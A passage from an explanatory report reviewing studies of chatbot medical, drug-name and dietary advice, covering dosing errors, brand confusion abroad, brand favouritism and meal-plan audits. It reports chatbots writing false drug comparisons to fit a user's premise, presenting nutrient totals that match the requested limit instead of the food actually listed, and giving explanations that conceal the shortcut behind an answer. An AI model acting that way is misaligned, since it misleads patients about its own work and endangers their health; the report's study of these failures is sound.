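| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |

A program that answered "no" every time would score 49.6%, and none of these models does much better. The newer models approve far fewer prohibited doses, but mostly because they answer "ambiguous" more often. GPT-5.6-terra correctly answered "no" to 48.2% of the prohibited doses, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's 49.1%. In most of the remaining cases, it chose "ambiguous" where the older model had chosen "yes". An "ambiguous" answer is safer if the person then asks a pharmacist, but it doesn't tell them that the dose is too high.

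When given the label facts, GPT-5.6-terra raised its overall score to only 67.0%. It still approved 14.9% of the prohibited doses and became worse at noticing missing information. When reminded to check the dose, timing and missing facts, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but it called so many questions ambiguous that its overall score fell to 30.9%. The difficulty seems to be applying the rules to a person's own account of what they took and when.

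The test uses a stricter dose limit than ordinary medical advice. The label for Extra Strength Tylenol sets a daily limit of 3,000 mg, below the general maximum of 4,000 mg, so a model can fail a question by approving a total that a doctor might accept. The researchers also asked the models to choose an answer and explain it in one or two sentences, whereas a chatbot in normal use has room to add conditions.

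Doses for children are harder still, since they often depend on age and weight. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* tested whether GPT-5, GPT-4o, Copilot and Gemini could spot errors in 60 children's prescriptions, written in two languages. Accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%, and Copilot did best. All four tools were right in both languages on only 23 of the 60, so a parent could get a different answer about the same prescription by switching chatbot or language. A model might be better or worse at proposing a dose than at checking a prescription.

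There is less evidence about chatbots naming the wrong form of a medicine, such as a tablet instead of a liquid. The Thai study tested this most directly, with four questions about which forms were available, and all three chatbots did poorly.

### Overstated benefits

A chatbot's answer can also make a drug sound better than the evidence suggests. Cherla, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models*, studied ten cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2019 and 2022. In the FDA's reviews, they found 38 uncertainties about the trial evidence. A common one was whether the results would apply to patients unlike those in the trial. Another came from single-arm trials, in which everyone takes the drug, so there is no comparison group to show how patients would have done without it.

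The researchers asked four models how well each drug worked, then asked whether anything about this was uncertain.

| Model | Uncertainties mentioned when asked how well the drug works | Uncertainties mentioned when asked what is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 of 38 | 8 of 38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 of 38 | 5 of 38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 of 38 | 5 of 38 |

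Even when asked directly, the models gave only about one in six on average. Most gave much the same general caveats for every drug, which would not help a patient choose between two treatments.

The study counted missing uncertainties, so it doesn't show how often models exaggerated a drug's effect on survival or made other false claims of benefit. It also didn't compare the models with doctors, who might not mention all 38 uncertainties either. Newer models have since replaced all four. The FDA reviews are public, so a newer chatbot with web search could find them, but it may not search for them when asked how well a drug works.

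### Unsafe answers, by chatbot

The audits of single drugs and doses don't measure how often a patient with an ordinary question gets unsafe advice. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions to four chatbots in late 2024. The questions covered internal medicine, women's health and children's health, so only some of the answers concerned medicines. Doctors rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They marked an answer as problematic if it fell below what a qualified specialist would write, and as unsafe if following it could cause harm.

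Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of problematic answers (21.6%), followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash (27.5%), GPT-4o (31.5%) and Llama 3 (43.2%). The share of unsafe answers was 5.0% for Claude, 13.1% for Llama and 13.5% for GPT-4o, with Gemini in between. In one unsafe answer, Llama told a breastfeeding mother that most pain medicines are safe after surgery, although opioids can slow a baby's breathing.

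Llama's answers contained false or outdated content more than three times as often as Claude's. But 18% to 22% of each chatbot's answers lacked important information. Choosing a better chatbot in 2024 would therefore have protected a patient from false statements much more than from omissions.

Draelos and colleagues estimate that even a 5% rate would mean more than two million unsafe answers a month in the United States. This estimate is rough because it applies the rate from their test to 43 million questions a month. The researchers chose questions that ask for advice because these carry the most risk, whereas many real questions only ask for information. Only one doctor judged each answer, so some ratings may reflect that doctor's own standards.

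The closest equivalent for 2026 models covers lung disease. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots in July 2026 on 150 questions, including some about medicines and self-treatment. A panel of doctors wrote the marking standard for each question in advance, using clinical guidelines where they existed. Two lung specialists then graded the answers without knowing which model had written them.

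| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Answers with a major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Consistent advice when asked again | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

These results look better than those from 2024, but the two studies used different questions and marking schemes, so they can't show how much chatbots improved. A third of the lung questions described emergencies, a far larger share than patients would normally ask about, and some of the failures were about how urgently to seek care. Only 20 questions were classed as treatment and self-management, too few for a reliable error rate on medicines alone. Developers have also released newer models since July.

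### When the model has the patient's records

Most of these audits give the model only a short question, and it might do better if it had information about the patient. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. They gave the health records of 277 adults in north-west England to gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and asked it to find problems with the patients' medicines and propose a remedy. The records included prescriptions, diagnoses and hospital stays, often going back many years, but not doctors' free-text notes. An experienced clinician then judged the results.

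The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who had none. It was much worse at identifying the problems and deciding what to do about them. It either identified every problem and proposed a suitable remedy, or correctly found nothing to change, for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

Only 25 of the 178 failures (14%) were factual errors, such as misstating what a branded heart medicine contained or treating a cream as if it carried the same risks as a tablet. In the rest, the model's advice didn't fit the patient's situation or how care works in practice. For example, it recommended that a frail 80-year-old woman restart all four heart medicines she had stopped nine months earlier. It also wrongly flagged one patient's two strengths of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as an accidental duplicate. Her doctor had combined them on purpose to make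 a 3.75 mg dose, which no single tablet contains.

Other recommendations had the right aim but an unsafe method. The model correctly identified amitriptyline as a poor choice for a 76-year-old with memory problems, but advised stopping it at once when she needed to reduce it gradually. A reader who checked the reason for stopping would have found it correct.

The true share of fully correct reviews could be higher or lower than 46.9%. The researchers deliberately included many patients with risky prescriptions, and the model had no access to reference books or to the doctors' notes, which might have explained some of the choices it flagged. But the clinician saw the model's conclusions before judging each case, which probably made agreement more likely. The model is also no longer new.

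A clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm and 43.5% only mild harm if someone had followed the advice without review. One failure was potentially severe because the model recommended immediately stopping verapamil, which the patient needed to control their heart rate. The model did worst with the patients who most need a medication review, averaging 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 for those taking 15 or more medicines, compared with 0.83 for those taking up to four.

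## What goes wrong when a model names a brand or a manufacturer?

A chatbot can describe a medicine correctly but give it the wrong name. It may confuse two drugs with similar names, or describe the American product when the reader's country uses the same brand name for a different one. It may favour well-known brands, or name a company that did not make the reader's tablets. Researchers have run several experiments on how models handle drug names, mostly with old or small models. One large audit counts how often models use brand names, but no known study measures how often they get the manufacturer wrong.

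### Swapping brand and generic names

A model that has learned that Advil is ibuprofen should answer a question equally well whichever name the question uses. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, tested this with multiple-choice questions from two medical exam collections, MedQA and MedMCQA. They began with RxNorm, a US database in which 2,271 generic names correspond to 6,961 brands, and narrowed it to 525 generic drugs with one brand each. They replaced the generic names in the questions with these brand names. Two physicians removed questions that no longer made sense, such as those in which a brand of skin cream had replaced a drug given into a vein. That left 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

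Accuracy fell by about four percentage points on average. The table gives five of the 23 models.

| Model | Accuracy with generic names | Accuracy with brand names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6% | 69.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% |

Gemini 1 Pro was one of only two models that did better with brand names.

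When the researchers asked the models directly to match brands with generics, most of the larger ones could do it, and the best scored over 97%. So a model can identify Advil as ibuprofen and still fail to use that fact when answering a question about something else, such as a side effect.

Accuracy may fall with brand names because they are much rarer than generic names in training text. In Dolma, a public collection of training text, the median generic name appeared 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. Another possible reason is that models partly remember the exam questions. Dolma contained passages from 99% of the MedQA test questions but only 34% of the MedMCQA ones, and accuracy fell less on MedQA. Gallifant and colleagues think the greater overlap and the smaller drop are linked, presumably because a model that has memorised a long case can still recognise it after one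 word changes.

Extra medical training made the problem worse. Two medically trained versions of Llama-3-8B scored far higher than the original model on the unaltered questions, but lost 14 and 15 points when the names changed, compared with 7 for the original. All these models are now old, so a current chatbot may lose less. But exam questions overwhelmingly use generic names, while patients often use brand names, so exam scores probably slightly overstate how well a model will answer patients.

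Models can also write as if two names for one drug were two drugs. *When Helpfulness Backfires* gives the example of a patient who asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, without knowing that Tylenol is acetaminophen. In its test of 50 such pairs, three GPT models wrote the false comparison every time. Llama3-70B did best, but refused only 21 of the 50 requests. When the prompt allowed refusal and reminded the models to recall how the names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 and correctly explained why. A patient who gets the false comparison might take both products and double the dose.

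### Guessing what a drug does from its name

Generic names contain clues because naming authorities give related drugs a shared part, such as "-cillin" for antibiotics related to penicillin. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models use these clues instead of knowledge about the drug itself.

Researchers took 655 name parts from a list kept by the American Medical Association and attached each one to a meaningless stem, producing invented drugs such as "dimicillin". They then asked ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, to identify each drug from four options, one of which was "non-existent drug". Models often chose the definition that fitted the ending instead. Larger models did this more than small ones, probably because they had learned the endings better. When a second task asked whether the invented drug worked for a particular condition,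 many models discussed it as a real medicine, usually without expressing doubt.

The researchers checked 70 of the answers that treated an invented drug as real. About 79% contained facts about real drugs, often because the model had mistaken the invented name for a brand name or other name of a real drug. The same thing could happen to a patient who misspells a medicine, and the answer would look sensible because most of it would be true of another drug.

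Mo and colleagues compared each drug's name with altered versions of it to find out how much models rely on the endings of real drugs' names. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Name in the question | Stem | Ending | Probability of the right definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ampicillin | real | real | 0.90 |
| dimicillin | invented | real | 0.70 |
| ampiglimto | real | invented | 0.20 |
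| dimiglimto | invented | invented | 0.10 |

The real name raises the probability by 0.80 compared with the nonsense word. In this example the model depends mainly on the ending, which alone raises the probability by 0.60, or 75% of the total. The stem alone raises it by 0.10, or 12.5%. The remaining 12.5% (0.90 − 0.70 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.10) appears only when the real stem and ending occur together, so it represents knowledge of ampicillin in particular.

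The researchers applied the method to 653 real drugs. In the multiple-choice task, the answers of OLMo-3-7B, a small model with public training data, depended mainly on the ending of the name for 18% of the drugs and on the whole name for another 18%. For 59%, the model responded to the real name much as it did to a nonsense word. When the question was about treating a condition, the shares were 12%, 26% and 51%.

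Those figures would probably be better for the drugs that most patients ask about. The list includes many obscure medicines, and more than a third of them appear fewer than 1,000 times in OLMo's training text. Ai2, which built OLMo, reports in *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) that the model depended more on the ending of a drug's name when the drug was rarer in training. However, the correlation was weak in the multiple-choice task (−0.21), and there was no clear correlation in the other task.

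Relying on the ending of a drug's name often gives the right class, but it fails when drugs in a class differ or when drugs with similar endings work differently. For instance, OLMo confused antazoline, an antihistamine, with naphazoline, a decongestant that narrows blood vessels, and attributed naphazoline's mechanism to antazoline.

Asking the model to explain its answers is unlikely to reveal the shortcut. The researchers asked OLMo to justify its answers for 70 real drugs whose definitions it had mostly inferred from the ending of the name. It chose the right definition for 56 of them but mentioned the ending in only three explanations.

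Brand names rarely contain clues to a drug's class. The ending of atorvastatin identifies it as a statin, but nothing in its brand name, Lipitor, does. This may partly explain why swapping in brand names lowered exam scores, although neither study tested the idea.

### When the name seems to list the ingredients

Some product names appear to describe their contents, which may make a model more likely to guess the ingredients from the name. New Snow Tablets, for example, contain no snow. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 220 traditional Chinese medicines chosen at random from China's official pharmacopoeia. The models were GPT-3.5 and seven small ones, five of them trained specially on Chinese medicine.

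The researchers first asked each model to list the ingredients of every product. All eight models were wrong about most of the products. One specialised model listed only antelope horn for Antelope Horn Capsules, leaving out the other nine ingredients. It also defaulted to common herbs, listing liquorice for 153 products when only 55 contain it. Another model gave ten ingredients for Xinnaojian Tablets, which contain only tea leaves, and rejected the correct answer when the researchers suggested it.

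In the second test, the models had to judge whether a list of ingredients matched a product. Half the lists were correct, and in the other half the researchers had replaced 50% of the ingredients, so guessing would score 50%. Seven of the eight models scored between 50% and 56%, several because they answered "yes" to nearly everything. DeepSeek-R1-7B, which reasons before answering, scored 71%. It never accepted a wrong list, but it rejected more than half of the correct ones.

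Models did much better when given pages from the pharmacopoeia. Llama3-Chinese-8B's score rose from 50% to 82%, but it still approved 39 of the 110 wrong lists. Much larger models may know these products better. A wrong list could harm someone who is allergic to an ingredient or takes other medicines that react badly with it, because a list inferred from the product's name can omit that ingredient.

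### One brand name, different drugs abroad

An American man travelling in Serbia ran out of Dilacor XR, a US brand of diltiazem that he took for blood pressure. A Serbian pharmacist gave him Dilacor, which in Serbia was a brand of digoxin. Digoxin treats heart failure and abnormal heart rhythms, and it is poisonous at doses not far above the useful one.

*Drug brand name may not have same ingredient in another country*, a medication-safety article for consumers, reports that the man felt his blood pressure medicine was not working, so he took an extra tablet each day. By the third day he was vomiting and had headaches and chest pain. An emergency doctor found the mistake, and the hospital gave him an antidote to digoxin.

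*FDA Warns Against Prescriptions From Abroad* (Kram, 2006) describes a warning that the FDA issued in January 2006. The FDA had compared American brand names with those in 28 other industrialised countries and found 18 foreign products that shared a brand name with an American medicine but had a different active ingredient. The American brand name Dilacor was also used for verapamil in Brazil and barnidipine in Argentina. Flomax was a treatment for an enlarged prostate in the United States but an anti-inflammatory drug in Italy.

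The warning lists another 105 American brands whose names look or sound very similar to foreign ones. The antidepressant Prozac, for example, resembles Prazac, which was a blood pressure drug in Denmark. The FDA checks proposed names against others on the American market, but no international body does the same across countries. The lists are now 20 years old, so some of these products may no longer be sold and new pairs of similar names may have appeared.

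No chatbot was involved in the Dilacor case, but one could easily make the same mistake. If someone in Belgrade asks in English what Dilacor is for, nothing in the question shows that they are in Serbia, and a model trained mostly on American pages would probably describe diltiazem. Even if everything it said about diltiazem were correct, the reader would have the wrong dose, warnings and interactions for their tablets.

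None of these studies tests how often this happens. There is some evidence that models assume an American setting. In *Curbside Chatbots*, an audit of mental health advice from 41 models (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), 19.9% of answers cited the FDA and fewer than 0.1% cited any other national regulator. But the researchers wrote their questions in American English from American accounts and never named a country, so a question that mentioned Serbia might get a better answer.

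Some developers already guard against shared brand names. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) describes a system that prompts a language model for the brand names of psychiatric drugs. The prompt restricts the search to medicines for illnesses of the nervous system, to exclude identical brand names from other fields. This filter would work for Norpramin, which was an antidepressant in the United States and an ulcer drug in Spain. A similar filter for heart medicines would not help with Dilacor, because the four drugs sold under that name all treat the heart or blood pressure. To tell them apart, the system would need the country where the drug is sold.

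Generic names are much safer across borders, though a few also differ between countries (acetaminophen is called paracetamol in most of the world). The consumer article advises travellers to carry a list of each medicine's brand and generic names and to tell the pharmacist why they take it. Giving a chatbot the same details would also help.

### Do models prefer brands?

In the same audit of mental health advice, models used a drug's brand name more often when the question came from a patient than from a clinician. Flathers and colleagues wrote 19 short mental health cases, each in three versions, with a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, or a person describing themselves. They followed each case with five questions, such as what the model would recommend or whether any medicines would help. Asking each question three times produced 35,055 answers.

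They then searched the answers for three drugs and their best-known brands. The table shows how many of the answers that named a drug used its brand name, with or without the generic name.

| Drug and brand | Clinician | Caregiver | Person asking for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 16.5% | 29.2% | 35.3% |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13.4% | 31.1% | 36.7% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67.1% | 84.8% | 85.0% |

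The counts behind these percentages show that patients were no more likely than clinicians to read the word "Zoloft", but were much less likely to get an answer that used only the generic name. From the same number of questions, models named sertraline, by either name, in 3,219 answers to clinicians and 1,349 answers to people asking for themselves. The brand name appeared in 532 of the answers to clinicians and 476 of the answers to patients.

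The models usually gave the generic name as well as the brand. Of the 476 answers to patients that included Zoloft, 447 also included sertraline, which helps someone match an answer to a packet. Vyvanse is more of a concern, because a third of the answers that named the drug to patients and caregivers used the brand alone. A reader might not learn the name that other companies use to sell the same ingredient.

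The audit can't show why the shares differ. The clinician's version resembled a medical chart and always named the illness. The patient's version was casual, with spelling mistakes, and named the illness in only seven of the 17 cases that described one. The models may have matched the style of the question. Flathers and colleagues accept that they can't separate this from the effects of marketing, but argue that in either case the model acts as an "unwitting sales representative" for one manufacturer. That seems too strong for sertraline, given how often both names appeared.

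The audit also doesn't measure cost. It recorded no prescriptions or purchases, and a patient who asks about Zoloft may still leave the pharmacy with generic sertraline. But some patients may insist on the brand, because many people wrongly believe that brand-name drugs are better than generics. A more direct test of bias would keep a question's wording fixed and ask the model to choose between a brand and its generic. Flathers and colleagues list such a comparison among their next steps.

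The audit has stronger evidence of favouritism among mental health apps. When asked about apps, models recommended Headspace and Calm for every case, including one that described ordinary stress and needed no treatment. In that case, 84% of answers recommended Headspace when the question was about apps, compared with 6.5% when the question was open. The two apps are widely downloaded and heavily funded, so they probably appear often in training text. Their popularity could produce this pattern without anyone trying to influence the models.

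### Advertising and attempts to influence answers

A company could pay for an advertisement beside a chatbot's answer or try to get its product into the answer itself. The audit provides no evidence about advertisements, because the researchers sent their questions directly to the models instead of using the consumer apps where advertisements would appear.

Flathers and colleagues are more concerned about generative engine optimisation, the marketing practice of writing web pages so that chatbots repeat their claims about a product. Companies have tailored web pages to search engines for two decades. As more people ask chatbots about treatments, the financial reward for appearing in the answers will grow. The researchers present their audit as a record from before the practice becomes widespread, and they don't claim that any drug company has changed a model's answers in this way.

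Influencing what chatbots say would probably be harder for an established drug than it was for bixonimania, an invented eye disease that chatbots picked up from a handful of pages. Thousands of independent pages already describe sertraline, for example. A new drug or little-known supplement has fewer, so a company's own material could make up most of what a model finds. Chatbots that search the web may be especially susceptible to this influence, as they probably were with bixonimania.

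Flathers and colleagues note that developers restrict medical advice in their usage policies and tell users not to rely on chatbots for medical decisions. These rules do little to control which products an answer names. A ban on advertisements near health questions would not control this either, because the brand would be part of the answer.

### The wrong manufacturer

No known study measures how often chatbots name the wrong manufacturer. The medicine audits graded details such as doses, warnings and side effects, and the drug-name experiments tested whether models understood the drug. The risks below follow from how companies make and sell medicines, and nobody has measured how common they are.

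A model can usually name the maker of a new, patented drug correctly, because one company sells it and thousands of pages name that company. Once the patent expires, many companies may make the same tablet, and a pharmacy can change supplier from month to month depending on price and stock. Companies also merge, sell products to each other and discontinue them. A model's training data can't include changes made after its cutoff, and even an up-to-date list of manufacturers would not show which one made a particular patient's tablets.

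Naming the wrong manufacturer matters most in a recall. A recall often covers certain batches from one company, while the same drug from other companies remains safe to use. If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that Company A makes their blood pressure tablets, and Company A then recalls a batch, the patient may stop a medicine they need. If Company A does make the tablets but the chatbot names Company B, the patient may keep taking tablets from the faulty batch. A shortage can cause similar confusion, because one company may run out while others still have stock.

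Tablets from different manufacturers can contain the same active ingredient but different dyes and fillers, which matters to the few people who react to them. They can also differ in colour, shape and markings. A patient whose new tablets don't match a chatbot's description may think the pharmacist made a mistake and stop taking them. Another may take the old and new tablets together, believing they are different medicines. Asking the chatbot to identify the tablet may not help, since in the Thai study chatbots did poorly at recognising medicines from descriptions.

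In 2023 the FDA warned ElectRx, a company that manages drug benefits for American employers, about replacing customers' prescription drugs with unapproved products from foreign pharmacies. The company told customers on its invoices that their medicine might look different or have an unfamiliar name because manufacturers use different brands in different countries (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA warns pharmacy benefit company for distributing unapproved foreign drugs*). If a customer typed the new name into a chatbot and it described an American drug with the same name instead of the foreign product, the answer could be dangerous.

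The maker's name can also reveal that kind of mistake. Watson Labs sold Dilacor XR in the United States, and a local company sold Dilacor in Serbia. A traveller who compared the two packets could have noticed the different companies and asked the pharmacist about them. The packet normally gives the active ingredient and batch number too, so it is a better source than a chatbot for checking a recall.

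## How safe is the dietary advice that chatbots give?

Chatbots often give sound general advice about healthy eating but are much less reliable when an illness makes exact amounts important. The evidence is moderate and comes mainly from one large audit that used deliberately difficult questions, several smaller tests of meal plans for invented patients, and a medical report on a man who poisoned himself. None of it shows how often real patients get harmful advice about food.

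The British Dietetic Association's *Can you trust AI for nutrition advice?* reports how ChatGPT and Google's AI answered when asked which diet is best for weight loss. Both replied that no single diet is best, and recommended balanced meals, whole foods and eating fewer calories than the body uses. This advice would suit many healthy adults, but it could be bad advice for someone whose illness is already making them lose weight.

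### Why diet is hard to get right

Diets have no equivalent of a medicine's regulator-approved label, and even specialist guidelines leave gaps. In *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning*, Shi, Hamdan and colleagues (2026) relied on expert opinion for daily limits on sodium, potassium, phosphorus and calcium for people with kidney failure, because the US National Kidney Foundation's guidelines gave no precise figures. A chatbot that gives an exact limit for one of these nutrients may be presenting one expert's judgement as a settled rule.

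Models also learn about diet from less reliable text. They make mistakes about rare contraindications partly because few documents mention them, whereas popular claims about food are everywhere and many are false. In *When AI gets health questions wrong*, the sports nutrition researcher Asker Jeukendrup describes nutrition as full of commercial claims, oversimplified messages and pseudoscience. Some of these claims could lead people to stop a medicine. Medical Brief's *AI medical diagnoses may include fake health info* reports that in Mount Sinai's tests of planted falsehoods, at least three models accepted the claim that tomatoes thin the blood as effectively as prescription anticoagulants.

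Even well-supported dietary advice may not suit the person asking. Leafy green vegetables are healthy for most people, but suddenly eating far more of them can make the anticoagulant warfarin less effective, because their vitamin K counteracts it. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, which tested advice for vegetarians and vegans, notes that recommendations also vary with which nutrients a country adds to its food, which supplements are sold there, and the person's blood test results. People rarely include all of this information in a question.

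### When healthy food is dangerous

Doctors commonly advise people with high blood pressure to eat less salt and more fruit and vegetables. Some people also switch to a salt substitute, which replaces some or all of the sodium chloride in table salt with potassium chloride. The switch is good for most people because less sodium and more potassium both tend to lower blood pressure, and healthy kidneys remove any extra potassium.

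In advanced kidney disease, the kidneys can't remove enough potassium, so it builds up in the blood and can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Some blood pressure drugs, including ramipril, raise potassium further. Most kidney patients have high blood pressure, so they are especially likely to come across the general advice for it. Shi and colleagues modelled the invented patients in their study on Americans receiving haemodialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, and 88% of the invented patients had high blood pressure.

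Suppose one of these patients limits salt to 5 grams a day, a common target, and then replaces all of it with pure potassium chloride. Potassium chloride is about 52% potassium by weight, so 5 grams contains roughly 2,600 mg of potassium. The average limit for the invented patients was 2,649 mg a day from all sources, so the salt substitute alone would use up almost the whole allowance. Many salt substitutes contain some ordinary salt and so have less potassium, but a smaller amount can still be too much on top of a normal diet.

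Cutting out every food that contains potassium would also be unsafe, because dialysis patients need enough energy and protein. They need more protein than most people, but protein-rich foods are often high in phosphorus, which can damage their bones, heart and blood vessels. A chatbot therefore has to work out quantities as well as list foods to eat and avoid.

### Meal plans for dialysis patients

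Shi and colleagues tested whether chatbots could plan meals for dialysis patients. Between February and April 2025, they gave four models the details of 50 invented patients. Each prompt included the patient's illnesses, food budget and preferences, along with a dietitian's targets for protein, calories and fibre and upper limits for several minerals. For each patient, the researchers requested a one-day meal plan with portion sizes and the amount of each nutrient.

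The researchers compared the nutrient totals with the patient's targets and limits, allowing a margin of 10%. They then looked up the foods in government nutrition databases and counted a model's total as correct if it was within 10% of the database total.

| Model | Potassium total met the limit | Potassium total was correct | Phosphorus total met the limit | Phosphorus total was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
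| ChatGPT-o3-mini | 96% | 40% | 92% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 10% | 92% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 8% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 | 76% | 20% | 70% | 6% |

Claude, for example, gave a potassium total that met the limit in every plan, but the total was correct in only one plan in ten. All four models underestimated potassium and phosphorus on average, so a patient who followed the plans would usually eat more of both than the stated totals. The percentages don't show how many plans exceeded a patient's limit, because a plan can understate its potassium and still contain a safe amount.

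The models probably wrote totals that fitted the request instead of adding up the foods. If a prompt sets a limit of 2,900 mg, a total just below that is a likely continuation, whatever the foods contain. The problem persisted even though the researchers turned on web search wherever a chatbot offered it.

Models do better when they only sort foods into categories. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 and Bing Chat classified foods by potassium content with 81% accuracy. A meal plan is harder because the model also has to estimate each portion and add up the day's food. A patient who sees a chatbot correctly classify bananas as high in potassium could then trust its daily totals too much.

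Many plans were also hard to follow. Claude included a dish, such as "Spanish flan", without listing its ingredients in 70% of its plans, and ChatGPT did so in 52%. Without the ingredients, a patient can't work out how much phosphorus the dish contains. About a third of ChatGPT's plans included unusual recommendations, such as drinking shots of olive oil. Problems like these were about twice as common when the patient preferred a particular cuisine.

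The reviewers recorded no hallucinations in any plan, but they counted incorrect nutrient totals separately. A false potassium total is a hallucination in the usual sense, and it matters more here than a strange recipe. Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

### Newer models and other diets

The best test of 2026 models on a strict medical diet concerns phenylketonuria, an inherited disease in which the body can't properly break down phenylalanine, one of the building blocks of protein. Too much phenylalanine causes permanent brain damage, but the body needs some and can't make it, so each patient has a prescribed daily amount.

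Kulu, Süzen and colleagues (2026), in *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans*, tested ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in February 2026. They invented eight patients, including infants and pregnant women, with daily prescriptions of 200 to 750 mg of phenylalanine. Each model wrote two diet plans per patient, one from a short request and one from a detailed prompt that included the prescription. The researchers calculated the nutrients in all 48 plans themselves.

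Phenylalanine was below the prescribed amount in 36 plans (75%). A shortage is less alarming than an excess, but over time it can slow an infant's growth. The 36 plans include small misses, because the researchers set no margin and counted a plan 1 mg below the prescription the same as one 200 mg below. Half the plans came from short requests that didn't state the prescribed amount, which a real patient would probably know.

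The models' phenylalanine figures showed no clear tendency to be too high or too low, but they could be far off for a single plan. If one plan overstates phenylalanine by 100 mg and another understates it by 100 mg, the average error is zero even though both plans are wrong. Three specialist dietitians, who didn't know which model had written each plan, gave higher ratings to the plans from detailed prompts but found no clear difference between the models.

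*Large Language Models as Clinical Nutrition Decision Tools* (2026) found that most models, when asked for the amounts of vitamins and minerals in diets for type 2 diabetes, gave only a target or an average for a few of them, usually sodium and calcium. None gave calculated amounts for each day, so the researchers couldn't check whether the diets were adequate. Leaving out potassium may not matter to someone with healthy kidneys, but diabetes often damages the kidneys, and 58% of the invented dialysis patients had diabetes.

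Several audits have found that AI meal plans contain too little food. In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (2026), the AI plans had on average 695 fewer calories a day than dietitians' plans. Carbohydrate supplied 32% to 36% of the energy in the AI plans, compared with 44% to 46% in the dietitians' plans. Teenagers need enough energy and nutrients to grow, but those who want to lose weight might welcome such a plan.

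*An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets* (2026) tested the kind of request an ordinary user might make and also found that the plans provided too little energy. Plans from ChatGPT and Copilot generally contained enough vitamins and minerals, though not every day. Gemini's plans often contained too little of them, especially the lower-calorie plans. These shortfalls would probably not harm someone who follows a plan for a day or two, but people with a long-term illness may follow one for months.

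All these studies used invented patients and nobody ate the meals, so the studies measured errors in the plans, not harm. A real patient might eat larger portions, skip a dish or show the plan to a dietitian. In the United States, people on dialysis must see a specialist dietitian at least once a month, which gives the dietitian a chance to catch a mistake.

### The BMJ Open audit

The most widely reported figure on chatbot health advice is that about half the answers are problematic. It comes from *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Tiller, Marcon and colleagues, BMJ Open, April 2026). In February 2025, the researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok), which produced 250 answers. Ten of the questions covered nutrition, and the rest covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells and athletic performance.

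Two experts in each subject rated the answers. They called an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead to harm or ineffective treatment. The definition therefore includes advice that would only waste money. The experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly.

Nutrition had the worst results of the five subjects. The paper compares the subjects using z-scores, which measure how far a result is from what chance alone would produce. A positive score means more problematic answers than expected.

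| Subject | Mean z-score |
|---|---|
| Nutrition | +4.35 |
| Athletic performance | +3.74 |
| Stem cells | +1.25 |
| Cancer | −2.12 |
| Vaccines | −2.57 |

These scores rank the subjects but aren't error rates, so a reader can't tell from +4.35 what share of nutrition answers was problematic. The ranking also depends on the ten questions chosen for each subject, and the nutrition questions may have been harder.

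*Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers* (Ticong, 2026) reports that chatbots gave 40 highly problematic answers to open questions, which usually asked for a list, and nine to closed questions, which often had one correct answer. If the researchers asked equal numbers of each, the rates were 32% and 7%. A request for a diet is an open question, since the chatbot has to choose the foods, the amounts and the reasons. Garg and Fetzer's test of nutrition claims used only closed questions, which may help explain why models did so well on it.

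The researchers chose subjects in which misinformation is common and wrote questions to push the models towards false claims or unsafe advice, so the 49.6% figure does not estimate how often chatbots mislead people in everyday use. To take an invented example, the question "Which foods cure arthritis?" assumes that some foods do, so it is more likely to produce a bad answer than "Does diet affect arthritis?" BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* acknowledges that this approach may have overstated the problem.

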